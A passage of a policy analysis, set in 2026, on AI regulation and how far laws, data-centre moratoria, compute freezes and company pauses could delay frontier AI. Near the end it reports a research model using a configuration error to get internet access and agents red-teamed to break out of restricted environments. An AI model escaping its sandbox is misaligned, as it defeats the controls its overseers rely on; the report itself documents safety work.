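It is hard to know how much of this the break-ins caused. Newsom had to sign or veto bills by the end of September anyway, and an expert panel had recommended the main idea in SB 813 a year earlier. But McNerney connected his bill to that week's news, saying people had just learned that AI posed "real threats to humanity". This fits the pattern Kingdon described, in which people attach a finished proposal to a sudden problem. The FRONTIER Act reached the House ten days after the Hugging Face attack ended, but its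 sponsors had already published a draft in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The accord is better evidence that the break-ins mattered. The White House had spent most of a year attacking state AI rules, but eleven weeks after the first break-in it obtained a promise of outside audits. An Anthropic researcher's public resignation and the companies' own calls for a slowdown had also added to the pressure, so the accord can't be attributed to the break-ins alone.

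Three months is also a short time in which to judge the response. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and at that pace a law prompted by the July attack would pass in December 2027. By November 2026, more than two dozen House members from both parties had already joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Trahan was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build new models.

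No focusing event drew attention to job loss in 2026, yet California passed SB 947 and SB 951 in the same weeks. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both, so a well-organised sponsor may be enough to pass a modest law. SB 947 passed the Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

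### Attempts to override the states

The states have written most of America's binding AI rules, and by 2 December 2026 Congress had not overridden them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to weaken the states' laws without Congress.

An executive order of December 2025 set up a group of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The White House proposed a light national framework in March 2026. In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues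 that neither a president nor the FTC has the power to cancel a state's law.

Pressure from Washington can weaken or stop state AI laws even without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the primary, 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

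As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan's revision of 19 November would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to that change, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January 2027, but they will have 56 of the 60 Senate votes they need.

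Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill in October. It would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model, but only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override SB 53. Safety campaigners said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic replied that it would revise the override and reconsider the thresholds.

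A federal law could either strengthen or weaken the present rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Fiefia accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying that three years is a lifetime in AI.

### From proposal to enforcement

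The European Union needed more than three years to regulate general-purpose AI models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first draft had no separate duties for these models. Legislators added those duties during the negotiations. The act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

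The act's rules for high-risk systems will take longer. They cover AI used in areas such as credit, policing and employment, including software that ranks job applicants or helps decide whom to dismiss. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them until December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028, more than seven years after the act was proposed. The EU can already enforce its rules on frontier models, but its main protections against AI in hiring and firing are still a year away.

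The postponement happened partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The first standard, on managing the quality of high-risk systems, received official recognition on 14 October 2026, more than two months after the original deadline for most of the rules.

American states are faster, especially if one counts only the bill that passes. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, but the state's effort began with SB 1047 in February 2024 and took nearly two years in all. California's workplace rules will have taken two years and seven months, from the introduction of SB 7 in December 2024 until SB 947 takes effect in July 2027. Colorado signed its AI Act in May 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it before it took effect.

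Executive action takes weeks, but a successor can undo it just as quickly. President Biden's order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, lasted less than 15 months.

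## Whether rules made for jobs or communities would slow frontier AI

Most rules that protect workers apply to employers and professions, so a law on dismissals or legal advice doesn't restrict which models an AI developer can train. Such a law could still delay the next frontier model by reducing the developer's income. It could also speed up the model's development if the developer moved chips and engineers into research from products it could no longer sell. Restrictions on data centres, where companies train and run models, limit computing power directly, even though many of the people demanding them are concerned about their electricity bills.

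### Where the chips would go

Developers can use many of the same chips to serve customers and to do research. If several states barred AI from giving legal and medical advice, the chips that had served those customers would become available for other work, as would the engineers who had adapted the model for hospitals and law firms. The developer has already paid for the chips, so it would have reason to use them for training. If it did, the public would lose a useful product and the more dangerous work would gain resources.

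One reply is that lost sales leave less money for the next set of chips. Another is that a technology improves more slowly when few people use it, as American nuclear power did after reactor orders stopped. Customers find faults that tests miss, and engineers learn to run models cheaply by serving millions of people. But limiting AI use in a few professions would deprive a developer of little of that experience, because everyone else would keep using the same model.

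Both arguments could be right at different times. A developer can't buy or sell many chips in a month, so research might speed up just after a limit took effect. The smaller budget would matter later, when the developer ordered fewer new chips than it otherwise would have.

### Losing a fifth of sales

Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of AI services a year and spends half of that on the computing needed to serve its customers. Leaving aside other costs, it puts the remaining $10 billion into training. Investors add another $10 billion, bringing the training budget to $20 billion.

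A deployment limit then removes a fifth of sales. The developer loses $4 billion of revenue, but the lost customers had been using $2 billion of computing, which it can now use for training. Its own contribution therefore falls from $10 billion to $8 billion. The effect on the total depends on the investors:

| What investors do | Their money | Training budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the loss | $12 billion | $20 billion | None |
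| Carry on as before | $10 billion | $18 billion | −10% |
| Cut back by a fifth | $8 billion | $16 billion | −20% |
| Cut back by half | $5 billion | $13 billion | −35% |

More generally, if sales pay for a share *a* of training and investors withdraw a fraction *w* of their money, the budget falls by 0.2*a* + (1 − *a*)*w*. If a developer relies mostly on investors, the lost sales barely reduce its budget unless they also lead investors to withdraw money.

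In this example, moving chips into research halves the direct loss but doesn't increase the training budget. The budget would grow only if investors added more than $2 billion or the lost business was unprofitable. Some of it might be unprofitable, since companies often price a new product low to attract users. If each dollar of sales cost $1.20 to serve, losing $4 billion of sales would free $4.8 billion of computing and leave the developer with $0.8 billion more for training.

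Investors are paying for sales they expect in the future, so their reaction may have little to do with the lost fifth of current sales. They might ignore a rule they expected to be temporary, as the patient investors in Sterri and Skjelbred's argument would. But if a ban on AI lawyers led them to expect similar bans for accountants and programmers, they might cut funding sharply. The prospect of broad protection for office workers could then slow training more than any single ban. Nobody seems to have measured how AI investors respond to such rules. If training budgets double every year, a 10% cut would put a developer only about two months behind.

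### Research that replaces nobody

Developers also use AI inside their own laboratories to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Most job rules don't affect this. California's SB 947 applies when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone, and SB 951 applies when an employer makes a mass layoff. Neither applies to a laboratory that gives research to AI while it is still hiring people. Machine-learning researchers also don't need a licence, so they have no professional board to protect their work from competition.

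The diversion of chips is more worrying if AI systems can do useful research, because spare chips can then run these systems in place of scarce researchers, as well as train models. A rule that frees chips might therefore speed up research by more than one would expect from the amount of hardware. How much more depends on how well the systems work without people.

A job rule would have to be much blunter to affect AI laboratories. It could, for example, forbid anyone to build a system that can do a whole job unaided, on the grounds that such a system could also solve new problems and might be hard to control. Such a rule would limit AI development in order to protect jobs.

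### Electricity bills and training compute

Data centres are the main case where everyday grievances have led to rules that affect training compute. New York became the first state to act on 14 July 2026, when Governor Hochul signed an executive order pausing state environmental permits for large data centres (CBS News, *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). Her reasons were utility bills, water and noise (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026).

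The order covers new or expanded data centres able to draw at least 50 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 40,000 American homes. It exempts projects whose applications were already complete, and facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists university facilities and the Empire AI consortium among those exempt, and adds that local permits are unaffected. Hochul spoke of about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. It runs until the state finishes an environmental study.

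New York's legislature had separately passed a moratorium with a 20-megawatt threshold. On 2 December, supporters were still pressing Hochul to sign stricter legislation (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

Texas matters more because companies plan to build far more there. Its grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for new large data centres in August, pending an audit due on 10 December. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits in September but resumed on 17 November, at the urging of the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from 19 January until the legislature passes protections. These details come from *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the research firm Rystad Energy.

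Elsewhere, towns and counties had imposed most of the limits by July. That month, Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) counted fourteen state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centres. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium before New York's, but the governor vetoed it. A local refusal can stop one site without affecting sites in the next county.

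The federal proposal is much stricter. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed a long list of safeguards. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have very dense server racks or liquid cooling, which are typical of AI hardware. It has no exemption for hospitals or universities.

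To end the moratorium, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, and affected communities would be able to reject them. The bill's opening findings quote both forecasts of mass job loss and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

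A moratorium on AI data centres would limit AI development, though developers could keep training in the data centres they already had. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the plan in March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber.

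| Restriction | What it covers | What it leaves alone | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | State permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Completed applications, research, medical and some other uses | In force |
| Texas grid pause | New connections for large data centres | Connections already approved | In force, under review |
| Texas permit pause | State environmental permits | Permits already issued | Ended in November, may return |
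| Local refusals | One site, town or county | Everywhere else | Scattered |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres nationwide | Existing capacity | Not expected to pass |

### How much building the pauses hold back

Tech:NYC, which represents companies including Meta and Google, warned that New York's pause would encourage firms to invest elsewhere. This is plausible because a company training a model has little need to be near its customers. But there is no published count of projects that left New York or Texas because of a pause, and a company choosing between states can attribute its decision to the latest rule whatever its actual reasons. The Sanders bill tries to stop projects from moving abroad by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, but state governments have no such power over neighbouring states.

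Rystad Energy's forecast suggests that the pauses would cause little delay even without leakage. Rystad expects about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity to be delayed if Hinojosa's pause lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027. If the pauses last another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177. That 4% shortfall equals about three months of building at the pace Rystad expects. Most of the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030.

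The effect is small because most moratoria stop only projects that still need approval, which make up 16% of the planned capacity Rystad expects to be built. Slow construction is a bigger obstacle and will delay nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028 beyond its planned year. In a February report, the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists shortages of power and grid equipment among the causes, along with local opposition.

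These figures cover all data centres, so they may understate the effect on a single developer. Frontier training needs a few enormous sites, and losing one could hurt a company more than a national average suggests. But a developer short of computing power could protect its training runs by rationing customers' access instead.

Elections have made longer pauses possible. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, reports that these governors could halt about two-fifths of planned US data centres. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted twelve states where the winning or leading candidate had called for a pause. Rystad thinks the results will affect the conditions for building data centres more than the speed of construction, since most winners campaigned on making data centres pay their own grid costs.

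Those terms may outlast the moratoria. Virginia will require customers that sign contracts from January to commit for 14 years and to post as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, which could mean $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. A speculator hoping to find a tenant may give up, but a large AI company with a use for the site can probably afford it. So the rules could remove weaker bidders without slowing frontier AI.

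People who object to a data centre because of its effect on their bills may also drop the objection if someone else pays. They can block a site for a year or two, but resolving their complaints requires cheaper power and quieter fans, neither of which makes the next model less capable.

### Using jobs to win safety rules

Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless see everyday harms as a route to safety rules. They compare AI with the environment, which became a single cause after people campaigned separately about air quality, biodiversity and energy security. In the same way, anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. Officials could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks.

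The researchers call this path plausible but not automatic. They warn that a campaign might win only age limits or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving the state any new ability to supervise AI. The campaign might also help the industry dismiss AI risk as a moral panic. They want campaigners to deliberately link each harm to wider rules.

California's record gives the strategy little support so far, because neither its child-safety laws nor its job laws led to compulsory audits of frontier models. The Sanders bill, by contrast, would respond to anger about electricity and jobs with federal review of AI products. It has little chance of passing, probably in part because it asks for so much at once.

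Public attention has helped campaigners in New Mexico win support for a data center moratorium, but it may also lead to weaker rules. When four Democratic legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July 2026, colleagues called it "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to order one on her first day, and legislators were discussing an 18-month pause. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) attributes much of the change to Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre site that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four, now worries that late supporters will weaken the rules that follow the pause.

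Job loss may not be the best grievance to start with. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction 14. Jobs came first in the American message test, but that test did not include the environment. An environmental complaint may be easier to act on when it concerns a particular building that a council can refuse, whereas no single decision determines whether AI takes people's jobs.

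### Aid, party and dependence on growth

Even if job loss mobilises people, they may accept help without demanding limits on AI. The New Republic reports a poll of 2,511 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a campaigning group. At least 80% wanted government support for retraining workers who lose jobs to AI, and according to the article, respondents did not want to halt innovation. A government could meet much of that demand without restricting frontier models.

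But 60% in the same poll also wanted a pause on building data centres, which means many of these voters see aid and limits as compatible. Retraining is also a poor remedy if AI can do the new job before the worker has learned it.

The campaign might also divide the parties. AI threatens many office jobs first, and the Democrats attract more graduates. Republican voters in manual work might gain for a while from cheaper services and from building data centres, and lose their own jobs years later. By then, AI regulation could be a Democratic cause that Republicans oppose out of habit. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that, among the governors elected in November, 50% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans supported bans or moratoria on data centres.

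Milder rules divide the parties less than moratoria do. In the same count, 78% of the newly elected members of Congress supported some regulation or restriction of data centres, and Rystad reports bipartisan support for making data centres pay for grid capacity. But the rules both parties accept are also the least likely to delay frontier AI.

Divisions among workers may be harder to avoid. Data centres provide work for construction workers, even if the models run there later reduce office jobs. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs". In Illinois, talks on a data-centre bill broke down in the autumn, and environmental campaigners partly blamed proposals from organised labour, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*.

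A more lasting obstacle is that governments may come to rely on AI for growth. If the stock market and a large share of tax revenue depend on AI companies, finance ministers will hesitate to restrict them, especially if AI has reduced revenue from taxes on wages.

But Germany closed its reactors despite the expense, and many cities restrict housing even though this greatly reduces their growth. Politicians can also turn against a project they helped bring in. Nathan Small, who chairs New Mexico's House appropriations committee, backed Project Jupiter early on and now supports a moratorium. Still, giving up one source of electricity or one building site is easier than giving up the main source of growth, so this objection becomes stronger the longer governments wait.

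### A shock and a slow decline

How quickly jobs disappear may matter as much as how many. If AI eliminated ten million American jobs over ten years, the loss would be about 83,000 a month, in a country where roughly five million people leave or lose a job in an ordinary month. Retirement and attrition could hide much of it. Over one year, the loss would be about 830,000 a month, comparable to the worst months of the 2008–09 recession. If nobody found other work, unemployment would rise by two percentage points in about four months in the fast case and in more than three years in the slow case. A rise of two points would be enough to set off a backlash, according to a guess in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*.

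A slow decline would probably favour whoever was already organised. Each occupation would notice the threat at a different time and ask for its own protection, which would produce a patchwork of deployment limits with little effect on training. The parties would have years to take up fixed positions, but legislators would also have time to write careful rules and correct them.

A sudden wave of job losses would hit voters of both parties at the same time, and employers could hardly explain it as normal turnover. Politicians would want to act within weeks, using whatever proposals were ready. They would probably send money first, as in March 2020, when Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency. Limits on AI might follow if someone had already drafted them and could persuade legislators that aid wasn't enough.

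By then, however, AI would be able to replace ten million workers in a year. A development limit passed in response could delay only later systems, and the AI that had caused the job losses might already be doing much of the research.

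## How much delay regulation could achieve

How much a rule delays AI depends on how long the rule lasts, how much progress continues in the meantime, and how far behind the nearest developer is that the rule doesn't cover. Under simple assumptions, a five-year worldwide freeze on training compute would set AI back about three years. If China ignored the freeze, the delay would probably shrink to between six months and a little over a year. The measures American companies were proposing in late 2026 would delay AI by less than that, and the pauses those companies had taken lasted only weeks.

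### From the length of a rule to the length of a delay

Suppose a rule lasts *D* years and lets progress continue at a fraction *f* of its normal pace. When the rule ends, a developer has made *fD* years' worth of progress instead of *D*, so it is *D*(1 − *f*) years behind where it would have been. A five-year rule that halves the pace causes a delay of two and a half years. Only a rule that stops progress completely causes a delay as long as the rule.

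Estimating *f* requires a measure of progress, and a common choice is *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the operations, effective compute triples. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the rate of AI progress by the growth of a similar quantity.

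If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. These rates are close to the estimates that the research group Epoch AI has published for the years since 2020. Because the two rates multiply, their logarithms add, so algorithms account for log 3 / log 15, or about 41%, of progress.

If governments freeze training compute for five years but leave research alone, algorithms keep improving, so *f* is 0.41 and the delay is 5 × 0.59, or about 3.0 years. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary a lot. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, *f* rises to log 6 / log 30, about 0.53, and the delay falls to about 2.4 years.

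The freeze delays capabilities less if they were already close. A capability due *t* years after the freeze starts arrives after *t*/*f* years instead. With *f* at 0.41, a capability due in one year takes about two and a half, a delay of about a year and a half. Only capabilities due more than about two years into the freeze are delayed by the full three years.

### A rival outside the rule

Suppose a rival not covered by the rule trails the leader by *L* years. If the rival keeps its pace, it reaches each capability *L* years after the leader would have without the rule. The delay for the world is therefore the smaller of *D*(1 − *f*) and *L*. With a rival six months behind, leakage cuts the three-year delay to six months, even if no researchers or chips move. Making the rule stricter or longer would not add to the delay.

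China is the rival that matters most for the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and at times only four. Its index combines many benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the gap could be different for hacking or for automating AI research, the abilities a slowdown would mainly be meant to delay.

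*L* may also grow when the leader slows down, because followers copy the leader. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models (*distillation*), adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and read those laboratories' blog posts. Spies can steal what isn't published. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of this, Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind.

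If the rival's pace falls to a fraction *g* of normal, the maximum delay becomes *L* + *D*(1 − *g*). Suppose a Chinese developer is six and a half months behind and, without new American work to copy, could manage only 70% of its normal pace. Over five years, the maximum delay would rise to about two years. Nobody has measured *g*, and China could respond to an American slowdown by spending more.

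ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow AI development and probably keep its lead. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead. Withholding finished models probably would not, because Chinese companies would have less to copy, but it also wouldn't slow capability growth inside the laboratories. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also argue that a US slowdown would slow China. They work with the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want AI to develop more slowly.

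ChinaTalk also points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a developer that gives up compute falls behind less than one might expect. At 15-fold progress a year, a developer that gave up half of its training compute would fall only about three months behind. That helps a country keep its lead, but it also means a modest cut in compute would delay AI very little.

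### What could break the estimate

The five-year example treats algorithms and compute as separate, but researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) accounts for this dependence. It measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon. Five years of half-speed compute growth would then delay progress by two and a half years, rather than the one and a half in the original example. A complete freeze on compute growth would gradually push *f* towards zero, so the delay would be between three and five years.

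That model assumes people remain the source of new ideas. If AI systems took over the research, software might improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips. If they raised algorithmic progress to 30-fold a year, *f* would be 0.68, and a five-year freeze would delay progress by only 1.6 years. Progress without the freeze would also be much faster than it is now, so systems 1.6 years apart would differ much more than they do today.

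Developers might also catch up after a limit on training compute ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that such a limit leads to rapid progress later only if the policy ends suddenly or fails, and developers can return to roughly where they would have been. Five years of normal growth would multiply training compute by 3,125. If chip factories kept running during the freeze and developers then made a training run 25 times larger than the old limit, they would regain 1.2 of the three lost years in one step.

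A limit that loosens gradually avoids that jump. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof prefers caps or taxes that rise at an adjustable rate. Nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most useful, and a pause that ends too early may leave no more time at the critical moment than no pause would, or even less.

Growth in compute may slow even without regulation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will build in smaller steps, because the sums are enormous and the returns uncertain, and that larger projects take longer to complete. If compute would only have doubled each year without a freeze, a five-year freeze would cause a delay of about 1.9 years instead of 3.0.

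### What particular proposals would gain

A worldwide freeze on compute is far stricter than anything likely to pass soon. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of milder measures, including some that Anthropic has adopted or proposed. Under a *waiting period*, a developer that finishes a model must wait a set time before using it to help build the next one. This slows the feedback loop that people worry about most, in which each model speeds up work on its successor.

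The first five rows below come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
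| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for improving capabilities, from January 2027 | An intelligence explosion | About a year |

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of building a model. Pausing it for six weeks (42 days) delays progress by only two or three days, because researchers can keep running experiments and improving the models they already have. In the formula, *f* therefore stays at about 0.94. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay.

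A waiting period adds more delay because it applies again to each new model. The estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

The 15% cap would affect a larger share of a developer's activity. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. After a reallocation, those shares become 19% and 51%. A ban on AI lawyers might shift chips from serving customers to research, but the cap would shift them from research to serving customers.

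These figures are uncertain. Lifland describes the waiting-period results as medians of wide distributions, and nobody has checked the model against a real restriction, because there hasn't been one. The forecasters also prefer the policy that does best in the table. But the ranking makes sense even without the model, since a rule that covers most research should cause more delay than one that covers a single training run.

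### A law that arrives late

A rule can't delay an AI capability that arrives before the rule takes effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the pace of lawmakers to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown.

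Suppose someone introduces a federal bill in January 2027, when the new Congress meets. If it moved as fast as SB 53 did in California, it would take effect in January 2028. If it took as long as the EU did to gain enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the date would be April 2032.

Whether either date is too late depends on whose forecast is right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A five-year freeze that began two months before that date would delay the system by only about three months, because little of the work would remain. A bill that took two years, as California's whole effort did, would come too late to delay it.

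Slow forecasts leave regulators far more time. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in spring 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's demanding definition of AGI required AI to outperform nearly all professionals at almost every job that isn't mainly physical. On a 2050 timetable, even regulation at the EU's pace would arrive in time. But a five-year freeze starting in 2028 would end 17 years before AGI was expected, leaving developers plenty of time to catch up.

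A rule therefore achieves the most delay if it starts a few years before the capability it targets would arrive, but nobody knows when that will be. Legislators could pass a law early that lets an agency impose limits later. The agency could then act within weeks, although companies would have time to lobby it and a new president could replace its leaders.

### The pauses so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Thousands of people signed the letter, including leading AI researchers, but no laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

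The pauses of 2026 did happen, but they were much shorter. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The company cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be extremely good at hacking. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, then restarted it on 28 August.

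OpenAI stopped training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

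The new safeguards may delay progress more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. If that applied to everything the company ran, and progress was 15-fold a year, the result would be a one-time delay of about three and a half weeks. The company also had to move research into more secure environments, and in August it said a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting.

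Anthropic's pause was still in effect in early December. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. A reader replying to StanislavKrym thought the timetable mattered less than Anthropic's moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

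No outsider can confirm Anthropic's timetable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept shipping products, and its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, possibly because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

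A pause by one company delays frontier AI development directly by at most that company's lead over the next. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the direct delay would usually be a few months at most, and there would be none if the company that paused wasn't in front. A pause might still persuade others to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in the second half of 2026, but for their own reasons and at different times.

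### An extra year or two

In September 2026 Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also impose a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, and let the government block dangerous training or releases.

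By Lifland's figures, the waiting period would cause a delay of two to five months. An agency could lengthen the waiting period, and by blocking training it could in principle cause a delay of any length. The actual delay would depend on what the agency considered dangerous and whether it was willing to refuse a large company.

In a November memo that Ya Libnan describes, OpenAI's leaders instead suggested shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't.

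AI companies could agree to slow down without a law requiring it, but American competition law makes that risky. A court might treat such an agreement among rivals as an illegal restriction of output or innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. A government that wanted a voluntary slowdown could help by passing an exemption, which would be easier than writing technical rules.

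Other people want the tools for a slowdown to be developed before anyone decides whether to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. One such tool is an audited account of what a company's chips are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost every slowdown short of switching off the chips, including a waiting period, needs such an account. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden research on computers that nobody was checking. Such audits would also address Tech Trenches' complaint about Anthropic.

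Treaties would allow the longest delays. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

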